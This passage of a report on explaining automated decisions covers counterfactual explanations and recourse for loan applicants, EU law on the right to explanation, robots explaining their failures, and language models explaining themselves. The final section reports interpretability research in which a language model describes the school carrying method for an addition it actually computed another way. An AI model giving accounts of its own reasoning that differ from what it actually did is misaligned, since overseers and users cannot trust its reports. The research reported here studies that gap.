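| Lower debt | 4 | 1.33 | 4 |

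The applicant would have succeeded with €10,000 more income or about €6,700 less debt. To choose between such answers, Wachter and colleagues look for the changed application x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

Here x is the real application, x′ is the changed one, f(x′) is the changed application's score, and y′ is the required score. The first term penalizes missing that score, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The distance between the two applications is d.

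If distance is the sum of the changes, the best answer is to cut the debt. With λ at 1, the formula gives a cut of 0.61 and a score of 3.83. The applicant would still fail, because stopping slightly short of the target reduces the distance by more than it adds in penalty. With λ at 10, the score rises to 3.98. In practice, the program keeps raising λ until the score is close enough to the target.

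Minimizing the sum of the changes, rather than the sum of their squares, tends to produce explanations that change few features. Squaring penalizes one large change more than several small ones, so in this example the squared measure would lead to raising income by 0.31 and cutting debt by 0.46. Real applications can have dozens of features, and an explanation that adjusted all of them slightly would be hard to use.

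The distance also depends on the units. A year of employment and a euro of income have no natural exchange rate, so Wachter and colleagues divide each change by how much the feature typically varies:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ.

MADₖ, the *median absolute deviation* of feature k, is the median distance between the feature's median and the values for the people in the data. Suppose it is 2 for income and 0.5 for debt.

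| Change | Unscaled distance | Typical spread | Scaled distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income up by 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Debt down by 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 1.33 |

Scaling reverses the answer. The nearest successful application now has a higher income, although neither the applicant nor the bank's rule has changed.

Another of their examples shows that some scaling is necessary. They trained a network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. One student had an earlier grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. With unscaled, squared distances, the student would have needed a grade average of 8.4 to get an average prediction, on a scale that normally stops at 4. With the scaled sum, the student would have needed the same grades but an exam score of 34.9.

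The spread of a feature in the data is a poor guide to how hard that feature is for a particular person to change. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that one lender's data could make $5,000 of income equivalent to a year of employment, while a competitor's data could put the figure at $10,000. The two lenders could therefore give the same person different advice for reasons unrelated to that person. Barocas and colleagues think it would be more sensible to measure the money, time or effort each change takes, but this varies from person to person and the lender rarely knows it.

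The law school example also shows how counterfactuals can help people contest a decision. When Wachter and colleagues restricted race to the two values in the data, the explanations for black students included changing their race to white, which is direct evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. Race never appeared in the explanations for white students, even though the network was the same, so a feature can be missing from an explanation even when the model uses it.

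The loan applicant faces the same problem. If the bank still lists a debt that the applicant has repaid, an explanation that mentions only income won't reveal the error. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, which would make such mistakes easier to notice.

### From a changed application to an action

The advice to earn €10,000 more assumes that the applicant's debt would stay the same, but people often pay off some of their debt when their income rises. Suppose each extra unit of income cuts this applicant's debt by 0.2 units. Raising income by one unit adds 2 points directly and another 0.6 through the lower debt. The applicant needs 2 more points, so a rise of 2/2.6, or about 0.77 units (€7,700), is enough.

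Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, build this kind of reasoning into the search. *Recourse* means actions by which a person can turn an unfavourable automated decision into a favourable one. A counterfactual explanation tells people where they need to get to but not how to get there, so Karimi and colleagues search for the cheapest set of actions instead of the nearest successful application:

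minimise cost(A), subject to h(x_A) ≠ h(x),

where A is a set of actions, x_A is the person's situation after those actions have had their effects, and h is the bank's decision. They treat each action as an intervention in a structural causal model and work out x_A in three steps. For the loan applicant, the model's equation is debt = U − 0.2 × income, where U stands for everything else that affects the debt.

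1. *Abduction*: use the applicant's actual figures to find U. Since 2 = U − 0.8, U is 2.8.
2. *Action*: set income to its new value, 4.77.
3. *Prediction*: recalculate everything that depends on income. Debt falls to 2.8 − 0.95 = 1.85, and the score reaches 4.

Advice can also fail when following it changes another factor in the decision. If the better-paid job required a car loan, each extra unit of income might add 0.2 to the debt. An income of 5 would then give a score of only 3.4, so the applicant would still not qualify despite following the bank's advice exactly.

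Karimi and colleagues also separate features that people can act on from those that can change only indirectly, such as a credit score, which may rise when someone saves more. A third group, which includes race, cannot change at all. Earlier methods treated features as independent, so the second group served no purpose in them.

They tried their approach on German credit data. A 32-year-old man wanted to borrow $1,938 over 24 months, and the model classed him as a risky customer. The usual method recommended waiting until he was 38. Theirs recommended waiting one year and borrowing $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months. By their measure, this took 42% less effort. Across 50 rejected people, the usual method's recommendations took on average 39% more effort than theirs with one type of prediction model and 65% more with another.

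Karimi and colleagues prove that if the causal model is right, their recommendations never require more effort than the usual ones, so the experiment measures only how much effort they save. They estimated the causal equations by fitting straight lines to the data, then used the same equations to choose the actions and to calculate their effects. The figures therefore show how much effort people would save if the model were right.

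In another of their examples, an applicant earning $75,000 gets a $10,000 raise and saves 30% of it, and the extra $3,000 in the bank helps the application succeed. The calculation adds the savings immediately, but the applicant would need a year to save the money.

Wachter and colleagues had avoided causal models because they are hard to build and hard to explain to laypeople. A follow-up, *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020), supports much of this objection by showing that nobody can guarantee recourse without knowing the true equations. It proposes choosing actions that will probably work. Suppose the bank knows only that each extra unit of income cuts debt by somewhere between 0 and 0.4. A rise of 0.77 works if the true figure is at least 0.2, while a rise of 1 works in every case. The original counterfactual advice is the cautious choice here, but only because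 the bank can rule out the car loan.

Karimi and colleagues suggest calling the older explanations "contrastive", because these ignore causes in the world. In this report's terms, the older explanations are still counterfactual. Karimi and colleagues offer a how-to explanation, which a bank needs much more knowledge to give.

### What a bank leaves out

Lenders in the United States were explaining refusals long before researchers proposed counterfactual explanations for machine learning. Credit laws require them to give the *principal reasons* for a refusal, usually no more than four. A notice might list "length of employment" without saying whether it was too short or too long. This is a why-explanation, and it gives the applicant no target to reach.

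The two approaches can pick out different features. One method US regulators suggest is to compare the applicant with people who just passed and name the factor on which the applicant falls furthest behind. Suppose those people have an average income of 4.25 and an average debt of 1.5. The applicant is then 0.5 points behind on income and 1.5 behind on debt, so the principal reason is debt, whereas the feature picked out by the scaled counterfactual was income.

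Barocas and colleagues argue that the two answers serve different purposes, so neither is simply the correct one. Principal reasons tell applicants what counted against them, including things they cannot change. A counterfactual search that favours easy changes could make people think a decision was within their control when it depended mainly on something like race. Someone who wants to contest a decision may most need to know about the features that are hardest to change.

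Their other objections concern using counterfactuals as advice. Features do not correspond neatly to actions. A new job may raise an applicant's income but reset their length of employment to zero, and an explanation that mentions only income omits this effect. Someone might also turn down a job with better health insurance because a bank has told them that staying in their current job would help their credit.

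The scoring model may also change. Lenders retrain their models regularly, so an applicant who spends a year reaching a target may find that it has changed. According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues propose that the law treat a counterfactual explanation as a promise, so that an applicant who makes the recommended changes gets the loan even if the model has changed. This would make the advice much more valuable, but the lender would have to keep the promise even if new evidence showed that such loans were riskier than it had thought, so it would probably want the promise to expire.

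Even if the model stays the same, an applicant who overshoots the target can end up worse off. For example, the model might favour people who have spent two to four years in their job over those who have stayed for five or more. Loan decisions are also rarely just yes or no, because the interest rate can vary. An applicant may learn how to qualify at a high rate and never find out that a different change would have secured a lower one.

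The lender chooses which of these routes to mention, and it may pick the one that earns it the most, since it has no general duty to act in the applicant's interest. To choose well for the applicant, it would need to know about their health, family and plans, and collecting that information would intrude on their privacy. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because an explanation meant to give people more control would require them to give up some privacy.

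Offering several counterfactuals lets applicants choose for themselves, but it weakens one of the original arguments for the method, which is that it keeps the model secret. The loan applicant who receives both answers in the first table knows two points on the boundary between approval and refusal. Anyone who also knows that the rule is linear can draw a line through them and work out the decision for every other applicant. A neural network would take far more answers to reconstruct, but a more useful set of explanations would still reveal more of it.

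Counterfactual explanations can be true despite these objections. "With an income of 5, you would have got the loan" is true of the bank's rule on the day of the decision, with everything else unchanged. But it can mislead an applicant who treats it as a plan for getting a loan later, because the rule or the applicant's other circumstances may have changed by then.

### Properties that conflict

An explanation would be safer to act on if the change it named worked whatever else happened to the applicant. Raising income to 5 doesn't meet this standard, because with a debt of 3 the score would be only 1. If no applicant's debt ever exceeded 4, an income of 8 would always be enough, since 16 − 12 = 4, but reaching it requires a rise four times as large.

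For some decision rules, no such guarantee is possible. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) states nine desirable properties, or axioms, and proves that seven combinations of them cannot be satisfied in every case. A lender that matches loan size to the borrower's income illustrates two of these conflicts.

| | Small loan | Large loan |
|---|---|---|
| Low earner | Approved | Refused |
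| High earner | Refused | Approved |

Suppose a high earner asks for a small loan and is refused. Asking for a large loan would lead to approval, and so would becoming a low earner, but making both changes would lead to another refusal. Each change works only if the other is not made, so no method can always give an answer (*success*), cite only changes to the applicant's situation (*novelty*) and guarantee that these changes will alter the decision whatever else is true (*strong validity*).

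Another conflict affects banks that want to publish one explanation for everyone they refuse. Between them, the two refused applicants in the table cover every possible income and every possible loan size, so any advice common to both would tell at least one of them to have an income or loan size they already have. Therefore, a method that always has an answer and mentions only changes cannot give the same non-empty answer to everyone with the same decision.

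Amgoud and Cooper also distinguish two forms of counterfactual. A *sufficient reason* consists of new values that would produce a different decision, such as an income of 5, while a *necessary reason* is something in the actual case whose absence would have changed the decision. Necessary reasons often fail for numbers. For example, "If your income had not been 4, you would have got the loan" is false, because the bank would also have refused someone with an income of 3 and the same debt. A method that gives only necessary reasons will therefore sometimes produce no explanation.

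Each form can explain one decision or a whole class of decisions, and Amgoud and Cooper identify five types of counterfactual. Nearly every existing method produces the same type, a set of changes that would lead to a different decision for this person if everything else stayed the same. This is the weakest kind of sufficient reason, and an explanation of this kind always exists.

The theorems do not show how often these conflicts arise with real lending models, but they do show that a better search procedure could not remove them all. A bank that uses the common type of counterfactual could still make it more useful by telling the applicant which other features must not change.

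### What people do with counterfactual explanations

*If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 100 methods for generating counterfactuals and found that only 21% had been tested with users. Researchers had mostly based their distance formulas on their own sense of what makes a good explanation.

Psychologists have since compared counterfactual explanations with causal ones, such as "You were refused because your income was low", which this report calls why-explanations. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, asked 127 people to predict the decisions of a simple AI system. People who received counterfactual explanations predicted better than those who received none, but no better than those who received causal explanations. They were still more satisfied with the counterfactuals and trusted them more.

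Celar and Byrne, whose program judged whether people were over the drink-driving limit, found a similar gap in four experiments with 731 people in total. Participants considered counterfactuals more helpful than causal explanations, although both led to equally accurate predictions of what the program would decide. Counterfactuals had an advantage when people had to make the decisions themselves. Celar and Byrne think this is because a counterfactual makes people consider both what happened and what could have happened, whereas a causal explanation makes them think only about what happened.

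These results moderately support the first of Wachter and colleagues' purposes. Counterfactuals help people understand a simple system, and there is no sign in these results that they help less than ordinary reasons. But people's preference for counterfactuals exceeds any measured benefit to their predictions, so a bank that chose explanations by customer satisfaction would overestimate how much its customers had learned.

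Warren and colleagues also found that people understood explanations more easily when the features mentioned had a few fixed categories than when they were continuous quantities. Income and debt are continuous. Most methods for generating counterfactuals treat categorical and continuous features as equally easy to understand.

In medicine, the evidence for a benefit is weaker. Woodcock, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Symptom Checker*, showed 750 healthy people a video of a chatbot diagnosing either migraine or temporal arteritis, an inflammation of arteries in the head that is much less familiar than migraine. The chatbot either gave a counterfactual explanation, listed the inputs that had influenced the diagnosis, gave an explanation that appealed to other people (*social proof*), or gave no explanation.

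The type of explanation made no significant difference to trust for migraine (p = 0.65) or temporal arteritis (p = 0.09). Woodcock and colleagues conclude that explanations matter more when people know little about the disease. The p-value for temporal arteritis weakly supports this but is too high to establish it. Trust differed more clearly between the two diseases. The difference was significant for people who saw the list of inputs (p = 0.001), social proof (p = 0.049) or no explanation (p = 0.006), and just missed significance for those who saw the counterfactual (p = 0.053). The results for the counterfactual and social proof are too close to suggest that counterfactuals work differently.

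People's prior knowledge therefore seems to have mattered more than the form of the explanation. Likewise, an applicant who has been through several credit checks may get less from a counterfactual than a first-time applicant.

None of these experiments tested recourse, the third purpose, which has the least evidence from studies with people even though it has received the most mathematical work. Participants predicted decisions, made decisions themselves or rated explanations, but none had to raise their income or pay off a debt and then apply again.

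### What European law requires

In 2017, Wachter and colleagues argued that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, contained no legally binding right to an explanation of an automated decision. They proposed counterfactuals partly as explanations that companies could provide voluntarily. The EU's highest court has since interpreted the law differently.

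The case began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy enough. When CK asked how the agency had reached this result, it told her it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The information it sent even suggested that her credit standing was very good.

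An Austrian court found that this was not enough, and another asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the agency had to provide. In February 2025, that court ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision about them was made. The company must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied" in a concise, easily understood form.

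The words "actually applied" mean that an explanation must be faithful to the real assessment. An account based on equal weights is not enough if the assessment worked in some other way, and the Court held that the agency must explain how it obtained the actual result. The Court also rejected the most literal kind of how-explanation, because neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be intelligible enough. A system's complexity does not excuse a company from explaining it.

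The Court then came close to what Wachter and colleagues had proposed. It said the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell CK to what extent a variation in her data would have led to a different result. This wording permits counterfactual explanations but does not require them. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), likewise describes them only as potentially appropriate.

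A single nearest counterfactual would probably not satisfy the judgment, which also requires that people be able to understand which of their personal data the company used. The loan applicant, if told only that an income of 5 would have been enough, would not learn that the bank considered debt. Showing how the result varies with each feature would meet this requirement better, though it would also reveal more of the scoring rule.

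A company cannot avoid that simply by claiming a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's and decides how much to disclose. The Court ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever disclosure would compromise a trade secret.

The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, while the EU's AI Act adds a right that can also apply when a person makes the decision with a system's help. Under *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, as SpringLex reproduces it, people can ask whoever used the system to explain its role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The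 system must also be listed as high-risk in Annex III, which includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 86 does not mention counterfactuals, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right.

Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but under the amended *Article 113*, the rules that classify the systems in Annex III as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027. The EU changed the Act's timetable in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), but it kept the general starting date of 2 August 2026, and EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* does not list Article 86 among the exceptions.

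It is therefore unclear whether someone whose bank refuses a loan today can rely on Article 86. An applicant could argue that the article applies because the system is listed in Annex III, and the bank could reply that no listed system is legally high-risk yet. Until December 2027, or until a court settles the question, the GDPR gives applicants the firmer right when the decision is fully automated.

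## A household robot that fails and needs help

When a robot stops in a kitchen, the person next to it can act on its explanation at once and soon find out whether the explanation was right, whereas someone refused a loan may need months to follow the bank's advice.

Suppose a robot has to fetch a cup from the dining table and stops because the cup is slightly out of reach.

| Type | Message | What the helper can do |
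|---|---|---|
| What | "I could not pick up the cup." | Look for the cause |
| Why | "I could not pick up the cup because it is too far away." | Choose a remedy, such as moving the cup, moving the robot or offering another cup |
| How-to | "Move the cup 15 centimetres towards me." | Carry out one remedy without knowing the cause |

The what-explanation does not identify the cause of the failure. The cup might also be hidden behind a carton or too close to other objects, and each problem needs a different remedy. The how-to explanation is the easiest to follow, but the robot must already know what would work, and the explanation does not help someone who cannot move the cup. The why-explanation requires the robot only to diagnose the problem, but the helper has to work out the remedy. A helper in a kitchen has a task to complete, unlike the people learning about the fitness monitor, who gained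 almost nothing from how-to answers.

### What an error message should include

In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) tested which details help non-experts when a robot can identify what went wrong but not how to fix it. They simulated a robot carrying objects, such as a milk carton, from a dining table to a kitchen counter. They combined six causes of failure with five objects to produce 30 failures. Some causes were visible in the scene, such as an object hidden behind another, while others were faults inside the robot.

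Five groups received different messages. For a hidden object, these were roughly as follows.

| Group | Message | Type |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | – | – |
| Action | The robot could not find the object. | What |
| Action and history | The robot finished scanning here but could not find the object. | What |
| Action and context | The robot could not find the object because it is hidden. | Why |
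| Action, history and context | The robot finished scanning here but could not find the object because it is hidden. | What and why |

Das and colleagues recruited 80 people online and excluded ten who made no mistakes even without explanations. That left 70, with 13 to 15 in each group. Participants watched three successful runs, then identified the cause and remedy of six failures without help. They did the same for another 12 failures with their group's messages. The researchers measured how much each person improved, using the F1 score:

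F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of a person's answers that were right and R is the share of the actual cases that the person found.

Messages with context helped people identify the cause more than no explanation (p = 0.0012) or messages without context (p = 0.014) did. They also helped people choose the remedy more than no explanation did (p = 0.007). *Explainable AI for System Failures* (2020), an earlier version of the work, found that context also improved the choice of remedy compared with action-only messages.

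Whether people can identify the remedy is more informative than whether they can identify the cause, because someone who has read that the object is hidden can name the cause with little insight but still has to work out what to do about it. Even so, this test was easier than a real failure, because every cause had exactly one remedy and nobody had to carry it out.

Das and colleagues also recommend including the history, but the evidence for that is weaker. People whose messages included the last completed action improved more than people who received no explanation. The researchers report no significant advantage over messages that left the history out, so the benefit may come from having any explanation.

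The full message was most useful for faults inside the robot. Compared with no explanation, it helped people identify the cause of these faults (p = 0.0018) and choose the right remedy (p = 0.044). For visible problems, it helped people identify the cause (p = 0.027) but did not significantly improve their choice of remedy, perhaps because they could often see for themselves what needed moving.

### Turning the robot's state into a sentence

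Das and colleagues wrote those messages by hand, then trained a neural network to produce the fullest kind. It treats explanation as translation from the robot's state into English:

1. An *encoder* reads the names of the objects near the robot and compresses them into a set of numbers.
2. The program adds the object the robot wants, its distances from that object and from its destination, its speed, and whether each action is running, finished or failed.
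3. A *decoder* uses all this to write the explanation one word at a time.

The researchers caused every fault themselves, so they could label it with its true cause instead of guessing. After training on 60 simulations in the kitchen, the network wrote exactly the right sentence for 81.81% of errors in an unfamiliar office, averaged over ten training runs.

A second study, with 41 people after exclusions, compared the network's explanations with handwritten ones and with none. The network's explanations helped people identify causes (p = 0.0005), but the improvement in choosing remedies was just short of significant (p = 0.060). Das and colleagues conclude that the network's explanations were as effective as the handwritten ones, because the two groups did not differ significantly. With 12 to 15 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real difference. The researchers also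 chose the best of their ten trained networks by its accuracy in the office, then tested people on failures in that same office. Accuracy in a new building would probably be lower.

### Requests that people can follow

A how-to explanation helps only if the helper understands it. Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery*, tested this with a browser game in which one person wrote a robot's request for help and others tried to carry it out. Only some helpers saw extra information, such as the names of the robot's parts. Across 1,302 attempts at four tasks, these informed helpers succeeded 76.2% of the time and uninformed helpers 47.9%.

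The gap was widest in a repair task, where helpers had to connect two parts with invented names such as "Vornak".

| How the request identified the parts | Informed helpers | Uninformed helpers |
|---|---|---|
| Names only | 88.9% | 7.3% |
| Names and appearance | 93.6% | 57.9% |
| Appearance only | 85.7% | 68.8% |

People who described colours and shapes may also have written clearer requests in other ways, so the descriptions may not account for the whole difference. But an uninformed helper had no way to find out which part was the Vornak, and a robot that asks its owner for "the LiDAR" could cause the same difficulty.

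Ekpo and colleagues also tested 24 requests written by three language models. Informed helpers succeeded with these 73.9% of the time and uninformed helpers 57.5%. In all four tasks, uninformed helpers did better with the models' requests than with people's, but the results came from separate studies, so differences between the participants could explain the gap.

### Working out what would have to change

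Das and colleagues' network selects from causes its developers listed in advance. It can identify that a cup is too far away, but not by how much. In *Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning* (2021), Brandão, Canal and colleagues calculate how much would have to change, using a *motion planner*, a program that finds a path for a robot's arm or body. The path must satisfy *constraints*, such as avoiding collisions and ending with the hand on the target.

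When the planner fails, their program solves the problem again with every combination of constraints. Three constraints give 2³ = 8 combinations. If a combination leaves out the target, the program still tries to get the hand as close to it as possible. Among the paths that avoid collisions, it then chooses the one with the lowest value of

C − βn + γd,

where C is the cost of the path, n is the number of constraints it keeps and d is the hand's remaining distance from the target. The weights β and γ set how much the last two matter.

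In one test, a robot could not reach a water tap. The program's explanation was that it would have found a path if there had been no limit on how far the arm could move between steps and the target had been 0.15 metres from its actual position. This is a counterfactual explanation, and both changes are necessary. It becomes a how-to explanation only when someone knows which direction to move the target and can make both changes. A tap is hard to move, but a helper might move the robot instead. Only a developer is likely to change the limit on the arm. Like recourse for a loan applicant, help for a robot requires actions that the person receiving the explanation can take.

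Other explanations from Brandão and colleagues concern the search. One planner chose a path around the wrong side of a table because it had only ten seconds to search, and would have found the user's preferred path in 30. Another started from an unsuitable first guess, and the program found one that worked. In a survey of 29 experienced roboticists, median satisfaction with each of the four explanations was 6 out of 7, compared with 4 for the failure messages of planners they already used. The participants were not comparing messages about the same failures, so the comparison is only rough.

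Three of them objected to the explanation about the first guess because they thought the planner should have tried several by default. If a program can find and safely apply a remedy, there is little reason for it to stop and explain the failure first.

### When people want an explanation

People watching a robot fail usually want to know why. In *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* (2020), 372 people watched a robot fail to hand over a cup that was slightly out of reach. In some versions it shook its head, and in some it moved its arm towards the cup. In every version, participants thought the robot should explain itself. When it did nothing, they also wanted to know about its earlier behaviour.

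*When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?* (Wachowiak et al., 2024) compared failures with other situations by showing 186 people 16 videos and asking how the robot should respond. The videos covered seven types of situation, including successes, errors and tasks beyond the robot's abilities. Giving the reason was one of the two highest-rated responses in every type except normal, successful behaviour. Apologies and requests for help suited far fewer situations. The demand for reasons after failures supports the suspicion that why-questions were rare in the group's later household robot survey because most of its scenes showed robots succeeding.

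A robot's surprising behavior can make people want an explanation even when nothing has gone wrong. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, described kitchen scenes to 33 people. In one, someone asks a robot to put cups from the table into the dishwasher, and it goes to the dishwasher first because it cannot open the door with its hands full. Each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.30. If their model used the ratings as recorded, the estimated probability rises from 42% at a rating of 1 to 71% at 2 and 89% at 3. But the 33 people gave 120 answers, which the analysis appears to treat as independent, so the estimate is less certain than it looks.

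Participants also rated how useful six kinds of content were, from 1 to 5.

| Content | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The key circumstances behind the action | 4.38 |
| The key circumstances and a redundant action | 4.06 |
| Many of the robot's current beliefs | 3.88 |
| Many of its current intentions | 3.34 |
| Its high-level goal | 1.59 |
| The specific action | 1.53 |

Explanations that stated the robot's goal scored badly, although adults in Kaptein and colleagues' study of belief-desire explanations had preferred goals to beliefs. The person in the dishwasher scene had just given the robot its goal, so hearing it again would tell them nothing new. Wang and colleagues propose that a robot keep, for each action, a list of the actions the user expects next. The robot would explain any action not on the list, then add it to the list to avoid repeating the explanation.

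In *Why Did the Robot Cross the Road?*, Taschdjian (2020) asked 120 people to imagine a robot that had folded a shirt while it was inside out. Each of three groups of about 40 saw one type of explanation as text, as icons and as a chart, and picked the best format. Participants therefore didn't compare types directly, although the results seem at first to favour contrastive explanations after a mistake.

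| Type | Content | Chose text | Chose icons | Chose chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | The owner's other shirts have a label inside the collar, but this one doesn't | 25 | 12 | 4 |
| Causal | The robot saw no label inside the collar, so it couldn't tell which side was out | 16 | 11 | 13 |
| Example | The last three shirts had labels inside the collar | 21 | 11 | 9 |

Taschdjian concludes that people preferred text, especially for contrastive explanations. The survey supports the preference for text, but nobody compared a contrastive explanation with a causal one, so it cannot show which type people prefer. The causal explanation seems the most useful for an owner who wants to prevent the mistake, because it states directly that the robot relies on the label.

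### Getting help and learning

An explanation that helps a person finish a task may not prepare them to do it alone later. In *Let people fail!*, Matarese, Rea and colleagues (2024) gave 55 people half an hour to learn to run a simulated nuclear power plant. Twenty-two could ask a computer what it would do next and why, another 22 could ask a humanoid robot the same questions, and 11 had no help. Everyone then ran the plant without further training and took a test.

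The self-taught group scored significantly higher on the test than three of the four groups with help, although the researchers had expected people with help to learn more. The four groups differed in whether the help came from a computer or a robot and in how it selected its reasons. The self-taught participants made decisions faster and tried more actions, but they also damaged the simulated plant more often. Learning through such mistakes is harmless in a simulation but could cause real damage with a robot holding a glass.

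The self-taught group was small, and everyone in the group that had help could get suggestions as well as reasons. The suggestions alone may have stopped people from experimenting, so the study does not show that explanations reduce learning. It is still a reason to test whether a robot's owner can fix a repeated fault without being told how.

Half the people who received help were given contrastive reasons. The program predicted the user's next action and cited a condition that distinguished that action from the one it suggested. People who asked why followed the robot's suggestions about 65% of the time when it gave contrastive reasons, compared with 47% for the computer (p = 0.038).

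### Diagnosis with language and vision models

Since 2025, many researchers have used language models, or *vision-language models* that also take in images, to explain robot failures. The model in *Learning Actionable Manipulation Recovery via Counterfactual Failure Synthesis* (2026) takes a video of an attempt and outputs whether the attempt failed, what type of failure it was, and how to correct it. These outputs correspond closely to the what-, why- and how-to explanations for the cup, but the correction goes to the robot's controller instead of a person. In *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols* (2025), Zeng, Zhou and colleagues collected 5,202 recordings of real robots to train and test such models, and used one of the models to help a robot recover from its failures.

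Some of these systems have improved recovery. In *FailSafe* (2025), a vision-language model checks a simulated robot arm every ten steps and takes over if it detects a failure. This raised the success rates of two already strong control programs by 8.0% and 4.0%. *RAIDER* (2025) describes a language-model agent that uses other programs to check what has gone wrong. In a comparison of prompts, the success rate was 36.8% with a description of the scene, 85.1% with the agent's explanation of the problem, and 69.0% with both. Adding the description to the explanation apparently reduced the agent's success, much as superfluous details lowered the ratings of Wang and colleagues' explanations.

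A model's diagnosis is more reliable when it can consult the robot's own records. Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, built such a system for a wheelchair with a robotic arm. When a user asks why the robot cannot grasp a "greenish cup", a language model makes up to four checks:

1. Does the robot know this kind of object?
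2. Can it already perform the action?
3. Has it located the object in the current scene?
4. Is a missing precondition blocking the action?

If the robot cannot perform an action even though nothing is blocking it, the system explains that the robot has not learned the action. In tests on 40 recorded situations, each run three times, the system correctly explained every case of an undetected object and 78.8% of the missing preconditions. A vision-language model given only the camera image did considerably worse. Some errors came from names in the robot's database. It listed a kitchen cabinet by its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes mistook for an Ikea bag. Adding a dictionary of such names raised accuracy on preconditions to 92.4%.

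### When the explanation is wrong

A wrong explanation can lead the helper to try the wrong fix. Das and colleagues' network often confused objects that were too far away with objects that were too close to others. A helper told that a cup was too far away, when it was actually too close to a bottle, might push the cup towards the robot without separating it from the bottle. The network also sometimes described a fault in the robot's controller as an object out of reach, and moving the object would not fix that fault.

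An incomplete explanation can be just as unhelpful. In *Which Hand Was Late?*, Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026) simulated two robot arms opening a locked door, one turning a key while the other pushed. They then replayed 386 failures with different corrections.

| Cause | Failures | Correct the timing | Push harder | Do both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad timing | 133 | 127 repaired | – | – |
| Weak push | 134 | – | 81 repaired | – |
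| Both | 119 | 3 repaired | 0 repaired | 81 repaired |

A program that named a single cause repaired 211 failures within two attempts. Another program checked only whether the two actions had overlapped, tried the matching correction, and applied both corrections if that failed. It repaired 297, as many as a program that was given the true cause. The robot often could not tell whether a late push had also been too weak, because none of its sensors measured how much force the lock required. It would therefore give a better explanation by saying "The timing was wrong, and the push may also have been too weak" than by confidently choosing one cause.

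Bonin and colleagues also asked a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL 8B, whether the hand with the key had been late. They measured how often its answers ranked a late attempt above one that had failed because of a weak push. The rate ranged from 47% to 98% across three wordings of the question, where chance is 50%. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activity scored about 99%, so the model contained the information even when its answers did not reflect it.

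A person who can see the robot's mistake should be able to correct it. Besch and colleagues let users reject an explanation, for example by replying that a drawer is closed when the robot believes it is open. The robot then updates its record and offers the action again. For a drawer, the program simply replaces the robot's belief with the user's, so a mistaken user could introduce a new error. If the robot cannot find an object, a vision-language model looks for it in the camera image and may suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view. These suggestions were right 78.1% of the time. Besch and colleagues have not yet tested the system in a user study.

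## Language models that explain themselves

A person who can see that a drawer is closed can correct a robot that has recorded it as open, but nobody can look at a language model's reasons in the same way. A language model produces text a word or so at a time, using patterns it learned from enormous amounts of writing, including explanations of every type. It can therefore answer "what?", "why?", "how?" and "what would have to change?" fluently, whether or not the answer is true of the model itself.

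Researchers can check a language model's explanation of its own behavior by tracing the model's internal activity. They can also change the input and see whether the model then behaves as the explanation implies.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, traced what happens inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it answers simple questions, such as the sum 36 + 59 (*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, 2025).

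The model answered 95. When the researchers asked how it had got there, it described the method that children learn at school: 6 and 9 make 15, carry the 1, then 3, 5 and 1 make 9. The traced activity showed two calculations running in parallel:

- *Rough size*: one path combined a number near 36 with a number near 60 and arrived at a total of about 92.
- *Last digit*: another path used a memorised fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

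The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Carrying a 1 was not among the traced steps.

Anthropic suggests the mismatch comes from training. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people had written, which describe the school method. It had to learn to add without such a description, so it developed its own method.

The traced steps are a how-explanation in Zednik's sense. The model's account is false as a how-explanation but works well as a justification, because its arithmetic is correct throughout and shows that 95 is the right answer. Readers therefore cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by checking whether it makes sense.

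The researchers can test whether a traced step affects the answer by altering it. When the model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, its activity first represented Texas and then Austin. The researchers replaced the activity for Texas with activity for California, and the answer changed to Sacramento.

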